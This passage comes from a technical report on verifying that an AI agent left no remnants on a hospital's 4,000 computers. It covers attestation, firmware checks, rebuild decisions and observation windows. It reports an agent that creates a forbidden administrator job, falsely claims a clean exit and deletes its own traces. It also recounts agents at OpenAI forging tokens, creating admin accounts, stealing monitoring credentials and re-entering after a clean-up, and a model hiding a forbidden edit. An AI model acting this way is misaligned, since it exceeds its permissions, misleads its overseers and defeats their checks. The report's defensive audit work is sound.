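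The method also works for memory. Windows keeps a list of running programs, and a rootkit can remove a program from the list without stopping it. But the program still needs certain data in memory, so a tool that searches a full copy of memory for that data can find a program missing from the list.

Cross-view comparison has several blind spots:

- It finds only things that hide. A scheduled job with a dull name appears in both views.
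- Files come and go between the first list and the second, which produces false alarms.
- If the rootkit can control the program that copies the memory or disk, it can make both views agree. Copying from outside the running system reduces this risk.
- If the disk's own firmware returns false contents, even a trusted computer will receive them.
- A program that exists only in memory leaves no file for the disk comparison, and a restart may remove it before anyone looks.

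The baseline comparison covers the first of these. The two methods together still depend on how carefully somebody explains the results.

A third test is adapted from CyberPersistBench. The investigators can start a duplicate of the disk as a virtual machine on an isolated network, with the agent's account disabled. They restart it several times, log in, move the clock forward by a few weeks, and record every program that starts. If the hospital has a full image from before the run, they repeat the test on that image and compare the results. This could expose a job set for next Tuesday without anyone having to recognise it in a list. It would miss a remnant that runs only after receiving a message from the internet, or one that stays inactive in a virtual machine.

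How often these searches find a remnant depends on the tool, the kind of remnant and the machine. A detection rate measured in a laboratory on well-known rootkits may be far too high for a new one, and is little help in estimating how often a search would find an instruction left in an AI agent's memory. The hospital can measure its own rates by planting harmless canaries of each kind on some machines and counting how many the searchers find, provided the searchers don't know where the canaries are. The auditor needs those rates to calculate how strongly a clean result suggests that nothing was left behind.

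### What counts as an explanation

A difference from the baseline counts as explained only when evidence from outside the agent accounts for it. For example, a changed program file might match the manufacturer's hash, or a new account might match a dated request to the IT help desk.

Comparing the computers with one another saves the auditor a lot of work. If the same 46 program files have changed in the same way on all 4,000 machines, the auditor has to explain those changes only once. A change on a single machine stands out and deserves attention. But a remnant that the agent left on every machine will look normal, so the auditor also has to check the most common changes against the agreed list.

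Investigators should word their findings to match what they searched. After the May campaign, Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) stated that the incident was strictly limited to the company's GitHub environment, where it keeps source code, and that nobody had gained unauthorised access to customers' production systems. The company gave the security firm Mandiant access to its logs for a separate audit. Logs can support a finding that investigators saw no sign of access elsewhere, but they can show that there was none only if they would have recorded every such access.

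### One hospital computer

Computer 2260 is one of the six with unexplained changes. The reconstruction did not explain three things there: a second Dunlin file that the agent had reported deleting, the 22:09 transfer from the patient database, and the scheduled job that appeared before midnight.

At 09:10 the investigators disconnect the computer, copy its memory and save its lists. At 09:40 they cut the power and copy the disk. The memory contains 118 running programs, all from files with known hashes. It also contains code that belongs to no file, but this code is in the web browser's memory, and browsers routinely generate code while they run. The investigators accept that explanation after finding similar code on two other computers with the same browser.

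In the cross-view comparison, 14 files appear in only one of the two lists. All 14 are logs or temporary files that Windows created or deleted between the saved list and the disk copy. The comparison with the 21:00 baseline produces 1,202 differences.

| Difference | Number | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in folders for logs, caches and temporary data | 1,131 | None is a program or script, and no start-up entry refers to one | Explained |
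| Changed program files | 46 | The hashes match the manufacturer's list for the patch | Agreed change |
| New antivirus data files | 19 | The hashes match the supplier's list | Explained |
| A missing Dunlin file and a missing Dunlin job | 2 | Both meet the manifest's conditions for deletion | Agreed change |
| A new member of the administrators' group | 1 | The help desk has a request from 06:50, and the technician confirms it | Explained |
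| An empty folder | 1 | The agent left a folder with the same name in the trial runs | Remnant |
| A new scheduled job | 1 | The login records point to the agent's account | Remnant |
| An unreadable file of 3 megabytes | 1 | Nobody can identify it | Open |

The explanation for the 1,131 files is the weakest, because it rests mainly on their location and on what has been ruled out. One of them could contain a copied password in plain text. The auditor uses a program to search them for the hospital's known account names, and reads 50 chosen at random.

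The scheduled job would run the patch installer from the hospital's update server at the next restart. The job lists the agent's account as its creator, but an administrator can change that name. The login records of the hospital's identity provider are better evidence. They show a login by the agent's account at 23:17 and no other login to the computer between 23:00 and midnight. The computer's own records show no login by a local account in that hour, so the agent very probably created the job.

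The agent may have meant the job as a precaution in case the patch had failed. The patch was already in place, so the job would have achieved nothing. But it would have run with administrator rights, and anyone who could replace the installer on the update server could have used the job to run a different program. The manifest allowed the agent to delete certain scheduled jobs but not to create any. The no-remnant claim and the scope claim are therefore both false, whatever the agent intended.

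The unreadable file dates from 22:10, a minute after the transfer from the patient database, so it could be a copy of patient data. It could also be one of the encrypted temporary files that the hospital's patient-record program creates, but nobody used that program on computer 2260 that night. Without the key, the auditor can't tell which it is and reports the file as unresolved, with its hash and the time of the transfer.

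The second Dunlin file matches the baseline, so it does not appear among the differences. It is not a remnant, but its presence shows that the clean-up failed on this computer.

The auditor now knows exactly what the unwanted job looks like. The hospital has hourly lists of scheduled jobs from all 4,000 computers, so searching the other 3,999 for the same job takes only a few minutes. The search finds the job on 11 laptops, all of which the agent patched before midnight.

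## Checking firmware, attesting a machine's state and rebuilding it

The investigators have searched the hospital's disks, memory and settings, but not the firmware. When a search program reads a file, its request goes through the operating system to the disk, whose own firmware fetches the data. The motherboard's firmware also runs before the operating system and can alter it before any security tool starts. A search run from the operating system therefore can't show that the firmware is clean, because its results depend on the same firmware it would have to check.

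### LoJax, malware in the motherboard

The security company ESET (2018) discovered the first known use of such malware against real victims. The malware, which ESET named LoJax, infected UEFI, the firmware that starts most current PCs. ESET attributed it to Sednit, a group that the US Justice Department has blamed for hacking the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 election.

Sednit used three tools to infect a computer's firmware, all of which relied on a validly signed driver from a free, legitimate utility. The first recorded the computer's low-level settings, and the second copied the firmware from its chip to a file. The third added a malicious module to that copy and wrote it back to the chip, exploiting a known flaw if the chip was protected. From then on, the module put a program on the Windows disk and made sure it ran at start-up.

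Deleting that program, reinstalling Windows or fitting a new disk would have helped only briefly. The owner had to rewrite the chip with a clean image for that exact motherboard, or replace the motherboard. ESET also corrected its advice about Secure Boot, which checks the signatures of programs that the firmware loads. Secure Boot would not have stopped LoJax, because it guards against code from outside the chip and the LoJax module was stored on the chip.

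The attack worked only on computers with weak or badly configured write protection, so the hospital should check its oldest machines first. A technician can switch a computer off, read the chip with an external device and compare the code with the manufacturer's image. Comparing a hash of the chip's entire contents wouldn't work, because the chip also stores settings that differ from machine to machine. Software running on the computer can read the chip much faster, but malware could falsify the result.

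Disks, network cards and many other parts have their own firmware, and NIST notes that owners may rarely or never update it. NIST's guide for manufacturers, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), recommends that machines be able to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that happen, and recover securely. The hospital can't add these abilities to old equipment, but it can require them when it buys new machines.

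### Measured boot

Measured boot records what a computer loads as it starts, so that an outsider can check it later without opening the case. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, explain how it works on PCs with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security processor that may be a separate chip or part of the main processor. Each component hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM. The TPM has 24 registers for these measurements. Software can't write a value into a register directly, but can only ask the TPM to combine a new measurement with the old value:

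new value = H(old value, measurement)

This is the same construction as the hash chain for the log. To keep the numbers small, this example replaces the hash function with a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 0.

| Component | Normal measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement with an altered boot loader | Register afterwards |
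|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader, which starts the operating system | 275 | 159 | 903 | 787 |
| Core of the operating system | 638 | 751 | 638 | 147 |

Only the boot loader has changed, but the final value is 147 instead of 751. The altered boot loader can't prevent this, because the firmware measured it before it ran. It could still report a false measurement for the next component. Under the toy rule, reporting 242 instead of 638 would bring the register back to 751. With a real hash function, finding such a number is infeasible.

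The chain is weakest at its start, where the first piece of code has to measure itself. If attackers can rewrite that code, they can make it report the hash of the clean version. Some processors therefore check the firmware in hardware before it runs. ESET thinks that one such system, Intel Boot Guard, would have stopped the LoJax victim's computer from starting if it had been available and properly configured.

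### Quotes, challenges and reference values

To check computer 0417, the auditor sends it a fresh random number, called the challenge. The TPM signs its register values together with that number to produce a quote. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains that the challenge stops an attacker from sending a quote made before the computer was compromised.

The auditor also has to know which TPM signed the quote. Each TPM has a permanent endorsement key with a certificate, but *Peacock* (2026) points out that the TPM can't sign quotes with that key. The TPM creates a separate attestation key for this, and the auditor must confirm that both keys belong to the same TPM. Otherwise, a compromised computer could forward the challenge to an uncompromised one and return that computer's quote as its own, an attack that *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes for cloud servers. The hospital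 can prevent this by recording every computer's attestation key in the baseline before the agent has access.

Computer 0417 sends an event log with the quote, listing the individual measurements. The auditor then:

1. checks the signature and the challenge
2. recalculates the registers from the event log and compares them with the signed values
3. compares each measurement with reference values, the known hashes of approved components.

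Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* reports that the simpler method of comparing only the final register values fails at scale. If the hospital has five firmware versions, four boot loaders and six operating-system versions, their combinations can produce 120 different final values. With the event log, the auditor needs only 15 reference hashes.

Even those 15 can be hard to get. Lacko and Švenda found that hardware makers typically don't document how their firmware uses the TPM. The hospital can use quotes taken before the run as its reference, but they have the same limits as the rest of the baseline.

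### What a valid quote can miss

The unwanted scheduled job on computer 2260 would not have affected its quote, because boot measurements generally cover the start of the operating system and not the jobs it runs later. Linux can also measure the files of ordinary programs at launch, but *TPM-Attest* (2026) notes that this can't detect code an attacker later inserts into the running program's memory.

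A component can also be approved and still be unsafe. ESET (2026) found 11 old boot loaders, all signed by Microsoft, that attackers could use to get past Secure Boot on most UEFI computers. Attackers could bring their own copy, so the victim need not have used the software it came from. ESET reported the boot loaders in February, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June. The certificate behind them expired later that month, but Secure Boot ignores expiry dates, so this alone would not have blocked them. Measured boot can help if the auditor accepts only the boot loaders the hospital installed, because the attacker's copy would then show up as an unfamiliar hash. An auditor who accepts any boot loader with Microsoft's signature would miss the attack.

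The quote looks the same whether an unmeasured component is legitimate or malicious. According to a forum post, *Why PureBoot is superior security*, the security company AmberWolf found this problem in HP's ThinPro operating system in August 2026. The boot loader was measured, but the operating-system core it loaded was not. Openwall (2026) published a subtler case, in which the firmware could measure one copy of the partition table (the list of a disk's sections) while the computer used another.

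Lacko and Švenda built a tool that compares the event log with what the TPM receives. It runs the system in a virtual machine and intercepts every message to a simulated TPM. They tested successive versions of systemd, the software that starts services on most major Linux distributions, starting each one 1,000 times. The main event log was accurate, but some later measurements were in separate files. An auditor who doesn't know about those files can't explain the register values and may wrongly suspect tampering. The tool can't find a component that nobody measured, because no message about it reaches the TPM.

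The auditor's software can have flaws too. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-12681* describes one in a Google library for checking quotes. A specially written event log could add hashes to the checker's list of trusted ones, so a compromised computer could get its malware approved.

### Forged quotes and physical access

CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (August 2026) disclosed two flaws in the sample code that many manufacturers build their TPMs from. Someone with privileged access to a computer could use the flaws to get a false key certified and then forge quotes. AMD and Intel products were affected, and the status of 31 of the 37 listed suppliers was still unknown the day after publication. Manufacturers have released updates.

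This matters at the hospital because the agent has an administrator account. The hospital should install the updates before the run, and the auditor should accept only attestation keys recorded by then, which would exclude a false key certified during the night.

An attacker with physical access has more options. Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, attacked a laptop and a workstation whose TPMs were separate chips. They reset each chip without restarting the computer, fed it the measurements of a normal start, and unlocked the encrypted disk. Each attack took less than ten minutes. They recommend also requiring a PIN, which protects the disk but does not make a quote more trustworthy. They consider TPMs inside the main processor safer because an attacker can't easily reach the connection, but AMD's built-in TPM is among the products with the August flaws.

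Servers with protected areas in their processors have a similar weakness. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that records traffic between processor and memory. Earlier work had priced such equipment at about $170,000. They used the device to extract a signing key from a server with fully trusted status, and could then sign any report they liked. AMD says it plans no fix because it does not claim to protect against physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes, as a remedy, that a trusted organisation vouch for the machines it physically controls.

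So a quote is much more reliable when the potential attacker is remote than when they have physical access to the machine. Quotes from the hospital's own computers are useful for checking an agent that worked over the network. The auditor should give much less weight to quotes the security company offers from its own servers to prove that it runs only approved software there, because the company could have tampered with the hardware.

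### Proofs of secure erasure

A quote can at best identify the software that a computer loaded. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, Perito and Tsudik (2010) tried to show that a small device contains nothing else. The checker fills the device's entire writable memory with random data and asks for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so if the device returns all of it, no room was left for malware. The checker then installs clean software.

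Sending all the data back is slow, but if the checker asked only for a short hash, malware could calculate it piece by piece as the data arrived, without storing the data. Perito and Tsudik therefore ask for a message authentication code, a short value that depends on both the data and a key, and use the last few bytes sent as the key. The device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, so it must have stored all the data sent before it.

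The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker can change the software but not the hardware.
- The checker knows exactly how much writable memory the device has.
- The program that receives the data and calculates the reply is in read-only memory.
- Nobody else helps the device during the test. If another machine could store the data and calculate the reply, the malware could stay where it was.

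On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and calculating the reply took 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the method. To save time, the checker can test a random sample of blocks. In Perito and Tsudik's example, it tests 512 of 5,120 blocks. If malware occupies 1% of the blocks, their formula gives a 99.4% chance of catching it (the paper prints 99.94%, apparently by mistake). The checker would catch a remnant that fits in one 128-byte block only about 10% of the time.

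Karame and Li (2015), in *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors*, found that existing methods still used considerable time and energy on older sensors. De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *PURE*, built proofs of erasure, reset and update on a formally verified attestation design. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, dropped the assumption that the device gets no outside help. They proved three protocols secure, assuming only that communication with the helper is relatively slow.

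The method suits a simple sensor on a ward better than a PC. Sending 250 gigabytes over a fast office network would take only about 35 minutes, but PCs lack the read-only program that the proof needs. Their flash disks also have more storage cells than they report to the operating system. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) concludes that the most reliable way to confirm deletion on flash storage is to read every physical block, but that the time and cost make this impractical.

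### What a rebuild removes

Rebuilding a PC relies on the same idea as secure erasure but doesn't prove that the old contents are gone. The technician wipes the disk and reinstalls everything, so nobody has to identify what the agent left behind. The technician should use installation files from the manufacturer, check their hashes, and install from a write-protected memory stick prepared on a computer the agent could never reach. Resetting Windows from files already on the disk would not meet that standard.

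| Remnant | After a rebuild | What else the hospital has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Program, scheduled job or local account on the disk | Gone | Nothing |
| Code that exists only in memory | Gone | Nothing |
| Altered motherboard firmware | Still there | Rewrite the chip or replace the motherboard |
| Infected file in a backup | Returns when somebody restores it | Restore documents only, and check them first |
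| Cloud role or copied password | Still works | Revoke it |
| Altered installer on the update server | Returns with the next update | Rebuild that server first |

For network equipment, the hospital has to find out which layers a procedure replaces. NCSC's *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), a report by the UK's cybersecurity agency, describes malware in the boot loader of older Cisco firewalls that survived both restarts and firmware upgrades. It loaded a second program that could suppress chosen log messages, so the firewall's own log was also unreliable. Cisco's security research group, Cisco Talos, advises that another firewall backdoor, FIRESTARTER, can be removed by reimaging the device, which means reinstalling its software completely. An auditor should record whether a device was upgraded or reimaged, because the two may sound alike to a hospital manager.

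Reinstallation also doesn't necessarily destroy old data. Parts of deleted files can remain on the disk, and somebody may be able to recover them even though they no longer run. That matters if the agent left a copy of patient records. The current US guide, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced a 2014 version. It defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort, so the hospital has to decide who it is guarding against. One method is cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to an encrypted disk. It works only if the data were encrypted all along and nobody has kept a copy of the key.

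### What a rebuild costs

Suppose a technician needs two hours to rebuild a computer, including restoring the owner's programs and settings. Rebuilding all 4,000 computers would then take 8,000 hours, or about four and a half years of one person's work. Some clinical equipment would take longer, because only its supplier may be allowed to reinstall it. A mass rebuild also creates new risks, such as copying a wrong setting to every machine.

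Rebuilding a machine also destroys evidence. If the technicians had wiped computer 2260 at 08:00, the unreadable file would be gone, and nobody could find out whether it contained patient data. The investigators should copy the memory and disk before any rebuild, and the firmware too if they suspect it. They should keep the copies until any dispute is over, since they may be able to explain more later with a better tool or a recovered key.

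### A rule for the hospital

Let p be the chance that a computer still holds a harmful remnant that a rebuild would remove, L the loss that the remnant would cause, and C the cost of the rebuild. Rebuilding is worthwhile if

p × L > C

For an ordinary desktop, C might be $400 and L $40,000, so the hospital should rebuild if p is above 1%. For the update server, C might be $20,000 and L $10 million, because a remnant there could spread to every computer, so the threshold falls to 0.2%. These figures are invented and p is hard to estimate, but the calculation shows why the same evidence can justify rebuilding the server but not the desktop. In practice, the hospital could use a table.

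| Evidence | Ordinary computer | Server that controls or supplies others | Clinical equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unexplained | Keep it | Check the firmware and a quote, then keep it | Keep it |
| A remnant that investigators fully understand | Remove the remnant and search again | Rebuild | Have the supplier remove the remnant |
| A change that nobody can explain | Rebuild | Rebuild and rewrite the firmware | Restrict its network access and replace it when medical staff agree |
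| Altered firmware, or a program that hides itself | Replace the motherboard or the computer | Replace it | Replace it as soon as medical staff can spare it |

The 11 laptops have a scheduled job that the investigators understand, so removing the job and searching again is enough. Computer 2260 has the same job, but also an unreadable file and an unexplained transfer from the patient database, so the hospital should rebuild it. That would remove the surviving Dunlin file too. Each of the other five computers with unexplained changes needs a rebuild if the search doesn't explain all of its changes. Rebuilding all six would take about 12 hours.

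Before any of this, the hospital should check the update server, since the unwanted job would have run an installer from that server and the rebuilt computers will get their updates from it. If anything on the server remains unexplained, the hospital has to rebuild it before the other computers.

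## Confirming that it has stopped and cannot return

Rebuilding a computer removes the agent only from that computer. The agent may still be running somewhere else, and anyone who kept its passwords can log in to the rebuilt machine. To test the claim that the intervention has stopped, the auditor needs evidence that everything the agent ran or relied on has ended, and that nobody can use what is left to restart the intervention.

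### What has to have ended

A control server is a computer that sends a program its instructions. A tunnel is a connection that carries other traffic inside it, often past a firewall. A token is a digital pass that a service issues after a login, so the program does not have to send the password again. The service signs its tokens with a signing key, and anyone who has that key can make a valid token for any account.

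The operator can report on all of these, but for each one somebody else also holds a record.

| What must have ended | Record that can confirm it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | Program starts and stops in the log store, and a fresh list from each computer | The hospital |
| Copies on other machines | Connections from every computer the agent reached, and a search for its program's hash | The hospital, and the owners of any outside machines |
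| Queued jobs | Hourly lists of scheduled jobs, and the queues of the update server and cloud services | The hospital and its cloud provider |
| Control servers | The closure record, and the firewall's record of attempts to reach them | The hosting company and the hospital |
| Network tunnels | Open connections at the firewall, and traffic records outside it | The hospital and its internet provider |
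| Accounts | The time the account was disabled, and any later logins | The hospital's identity provider |
| Tokens | Each service's list of valid tokens and their expiry dates | The owner of each service |
| Signing keys | The replacement record, and the refusal of a token signed with the old key | The owner of each service |

Disabling an account doesn't always cancel the tokens it has already obtained. OpenAI says that on 9 July 2026, in the incident that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, agents obtained year-long tokens for its internal software store.

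An AI agent also can't act without its model. If another company runs the model, that company's usage records show whether requests from the agent continued after 04:00. An honest operator that runs the model itself may still lose track of it. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that every workload using the family of models behind the intrusion was shut down. The company then found another saved version from that family, which had been getting little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

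At the hospital, the agent's program had stopped by 04:00, but the scheduled job that the agent had created was still waiting to run on computer 2260 and 11 laptops, so the claim that the intervention had stopped fails. The log store shows that none of the 12 machines restarted before the investigators dealt with the job, so it never ran.

### Re-entry at OpenAI in July 2026

OpenAI cleaned up its software store twice that month. On 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to the store and created accounts there. They later installed add-ons that let them run commands. Their heavy use of the store made it unavailable late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised account, the add-ons and altered settings. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. At 01:16 UTC on 6 July, they brought a rebuilt store online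 with a block on the flaw the agents had used.

At first the repair seemed to work. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed later that day. But at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached a public website through a separate flaw that nobody had known about.

The rebuild could not remove what the agents' model had learned. Some of the new agents ran on a model whose training had overlapped with the first message board and the earlier internet access. OpenAI thinks that training had rewarded improvised communication and probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model. If so, part of what survived the clean-up was in the model's weights, and searching the store could not have found it.

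On 13 July, agents stole the store's signing key and used it to forge an administrator token. OpenAI learned of the stolen key only during its later investigation.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model, in a separate test, found what the earlier agents had left in a part of the store's cache that anyone could read without logging in. The leftover material included the encrypted signing key, what was needed to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens. The agents made a new administrator token, and the store accepted it. OpenAI notes that they did not need to keep an implant (a hidden program) on the target, because they could make new credentials at any time. An investigator who had checked the store for running programs and scheduled jobs the day before might have found nothing wrong.

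A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the first hours of 20 July they:

- removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created
- disabled 311 repositories, or storage areas, that agents had used for messages
- shut down six pods, which are groups of programs that run together, also created by models.

Responders also reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised and began to rebuild the surrounding systems. Stopping an agent does not close the accounts it has made. One administrator account, which an agent had created at 16:48 on 19 July, lasted until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the tests.

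Agents had also read 956 stored secrets that day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. After such a theft, investigators have to check whether anyone has tampered with the sensors before relying on a sensor record that shows no activity.

OpenAI is the main source for this episode. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. But the independent review by Wijk and colleagues covered events only up to 13 July and excluded the clean-up, so it can't confirm that there were no accounts beyond the 22.

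### Replacing credentials all at once

The makers of Trivy, a free program that scans software for security flaws, also had an intruder return after a clean-up. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers stole an access token in late February 2026. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used still-valid credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The team removed it within about three hours, but three days later the attackers published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's private code public.

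Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* suggests how the attackers may have kept their access. The team did not revoke all the old credentials at once, and replacing them took a few days. Anyone who still had a working token during that time could have used it to steal the new credentials.

The hospital should therefore revoke every affected credential before issuing new ones, and issue them from a computer that the agent never reached. This causes an outage, so medical staff have to agree to the time. The affected credentials may include more than the one account the hospital gave its agent, because an administrator can often read other passwords stored on a machine. The hospital must also replace its signing keys at the same time, because someone with an old key can keep making tokens even after the passwords change.

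### Why self-deletion is weak evidence

The agent reported that it had deleted its own files. This removed the program and most of the evidence of what it was, so the space left on the disk could look the same whether the agent had behaved well or had just opened a backdoor.

Intruders delete their tools for this reason. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that suspected Chinese spies installed on servers and network equipment. In several cases the intruders had removed it, and investigators found evidence of it only in backup images. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an early version of an Anthropic model also covered its tracks after making a forbidden edit, and described this as tidying.

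The remedy is to have a third party keep a sealed copy, made before the deletion. It could work like this:

1. When the agent finishes, the program that enforces the manifest pauses it.
2. A recorder outside the agent's control copies the agent's program, its memory, any scripts it wrote and its logs. The copy includes the text that the model received and produced, and any notes on the operator's servers.
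3. The recorder encrypts the copy and enters its hash in the tamper-evident log.
4. A custodian, such as a law firm, stores the copy and signs a receipt.
5. Only after the receipt arrives does the enforcing program let the agent delete its files.

The copy may contain patient data and the security company's trade secrets, so no single party should be able to open it. The hospital, the company and the auditor can each hold a share of the decryption key. Any two shares are enough to open the copy, so the company can't block an investigation by refusing to cooperate.

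If the program is identical on all 4,000 computers, the custodian needs only one copy of it and a hash from each computer. The memory will differ, so the custodian needs a copy from every computer. At 200 megabytes each, these copies would take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

A sealed copy covers only what the recorder could reach, so it would not include a second agent that nobody had listed. Somebody could also start the copy again, and it may contain working passwords. The hospital should revoke those passwords at once, and the list of agreed lasting changes should include the copy and its destruction date. OpenAI took similar precautions with the models from the July incident. It moved them to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

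Keeping a copy before deletion had already helped OpenAI. On 20 July its responders preserved files that agents had stored in an outside account, as part of removing those files from public view. The files included the Hugging Face credentials that exposed the link to the intrusion.

The hospital's manifest let the agent delete its files without requiring a sealed copy, so none exists. The auditor can check whether the hash of the program that ran matches the one recorded beforehand, but can't recover what was in the agent's memory.

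### The observation window

The observation window is the period after an intervention when people watch the systems for renewed activity. Seeing no activity is stronger evidence that nothing remains if a remnant would produce detectable activity often.

Suppose a remnant contacts an outside server at random times, on average once every T days, and the hospital watches for W days. Divide the window into n short, equal intervals. The chance of a contact in any one of them is about W/(nT), so the chance of silence in all of them is

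(1 − W/(nT))^n

As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

exp(−W/T)

A remnant that acts at random, on average once every 10 days (T = 10), has about a 5% chance of showing no activity for thirty days, and the chance rises to 72% if it acts on average once every 90 days (T = 90).

| Average time between contacts | Chance of silence for 30 days | For 90 days | For 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|
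| 10 days | 5% | 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 30 days | 37% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 90 days | 72% | 37% | 5% |

The window has to be about three times T to reduce the chance of silence to 5%. Malware that calls every fifteen minutes, as Emotet did, would probably show up within an hour. These percentages are the chance of silence if a remnant exists, not the chance that one exists.

Nobody at the hospital knows T, but after thirty quiet days the auditor can say that a remnant that calls at least every ten days is unlikely. Those thirty days provide little evidence about one that calls every three months.

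The formula depends on several assumptions:

- **Contacts are random, and their average rate stays the same.** A remnant that calls exactly every ten days is certain to call during a 30-day window. One that calls exactly every 90 days has a two-in-three chance of staying silent, if the window starts at a random point in its cycle.
- **The recorders catch every contact.** If they catch only half, the remnant with T = 10 escapes notice 22% of the time instead of 5%.
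- **The computer is on and connected.** A laptop that spends twenty of the thirty days in a drawer has had only a ten-day test.
- **The remnant does not change its behaviour because somebody is watching.**

Silence from several machines is more informative than silence from one, provided any remnants on them would act independently. If 11 laptops each had a remnant with T = 90, the chance that all 11 remnants would stay silent for thirty days is only about 2.6%.

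The recorders also have to cover equipment that people seldom check. Yoder and colleagues report that BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for 393 days on average, largely because the intruders put it on equipment that can't run the usual security tools. It may still have been communicating during that time. The logs from the original break-in were often gone by the time anyone looked, so the hospital should keep its logs for much longer than the window. Yoder and colleagues note that the management connections of such equipment should normally contact the internet only for updates and crash reports. Any other contact deserves investigation.

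The people monitoring should treat a contact as a warning even if nothing harmful follows. On some programmers' computers, the malicious version of Trivy installed a script that regularly checked an outside address for instructions. On 20 March the address returned only a link to a joke music video, according to Aqua Security, but by 22 March it was supplying an attack program.

### Remnants that wait for a trigger

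One copy of BRICKSTORM was programmed not to contact its control server until a date months in the future. The intruders installed it after the victim had begun its investigation, which Yoder and colleagues take as a sign that they were monitoring the response. Until that date, the chance of silence is 100%, however long the window has been open. The formula would give a falsely reassuring answer because it applies only when contact could come at any time.

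Other remnants stay inactive until a message arrives from outside or a user opens a certain file. A person with a stolen password can also wait. The attackers returned to Trivy 18 days after credentials were first replaced. If they did nothing visible in between, a two-week monitoring window would have ended without an alarm.

### Provoking a remnant

Instead of waiting, investigators can try to make a remnant act, most simply by restarting the device. In May 2018 the FBI was dealing with VPNFilter, malware on home and small-office routers and storage devices. A restart erased its later parts, but the first part survived and contacted an internet address for instructions. The FBI had seized that address and redirected the traffic, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *VPNFilter*. The Justice Department then asked owners to restart their devices so that this traffic would reveal which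 ones were infected. The restarts identified infections but did not remove the first part, which kept listening for instructions.

Investigators should restart the isolated copies used in the disk search before they restart any real machine. At the hospital, a restart would have triggered the scheduled job on 12 computers.

It is better to move the duplicates' clocks forward one day at a time, because a single jump of a year could skip a job that runs only on a particular day. The few weeks used in the disk search would not reach a trigger date months away, whereas 400 days can be covered in less than three days at ten minutes per simulated day. The isolated network needs a false time server that gives the same date, because a program may check the time elsewhere. It also needs to answer requests for outside addresses, or the remnant may stop trying before it reveals what it was trying to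 reach. If a program fails during the test, the cause may simply be an expired certificate.

Investigators also test the backups by restoring one taken during the run and one taken afterwards, again on an isolated network, and checking whether anything from the agent starts. A backup from 23:00 may contain the agent, so it is useful as evidence but dangerous to restore later. The hospital should label it and keep it out of ordinary use.

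Finally, the hospital can try the agent's old credentials on its real systems, with the auditor present and the system owners' permission. Someone enters the old password at every service that might accept it, including remote access, email and the cloud, then tries the saved tokens and keys. Each attempt should fail and appear in the identity provider's or the service's log. If an attempt fails but leaves no entry, logging isn't working, and the lack of earlier entries is weak evidence that the agent was inactive. Where a signing key may have leaked, the test should include a token signed with the old key, a check that OpenAI's software store would have failed on 19 July.

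## Calculating how much a clean search proves

The auditor already knows the no-remnant claim is false, because the agent left a scheduled job on 12 computers. The hospital still needs to know how likely it is that something else remains, especially on the update server. Suppose the investigators search that server as thoroughly as they searched computer 2260 and find nothing unexplained.

### Bayes' rule for one computer

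How much a clean search proves depends on two numbers. The prior is the chance, judged before the search, that the server holds a harmful remnant. The detection rate is the share of such remnants that the search finds.

With a prior of 5%, 500 of 10,000 servers in the same position would hold a remnant. A search with a 90% detection rate finds 450 of them and misses 50. The other 9,500 servers are clean and pass, so 50 of the 9,550 servers that pass hold a remnant, or about 0.5%. If the detection rate is only 50%, the search misses 250, and the chance that a server still holds a remnant after a clean search is 250 in 9,750, or about 2.6%.

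Bayes' rule puts this in general form. With q for the prior and s for the detection rate:

chance of a remnant after a clean search = q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q)

The formula assumes that a clean server always passes, which is reasonable if the investigators follow up every alarm until they can explain it.

The earlier rule for rebuilding set the threshold at 1% for an ordinary desktop and 0.2% for the update server. With a 5% prior, a clean search with a 90% detection rate would therefore be enough to keep the desktop but not the server.

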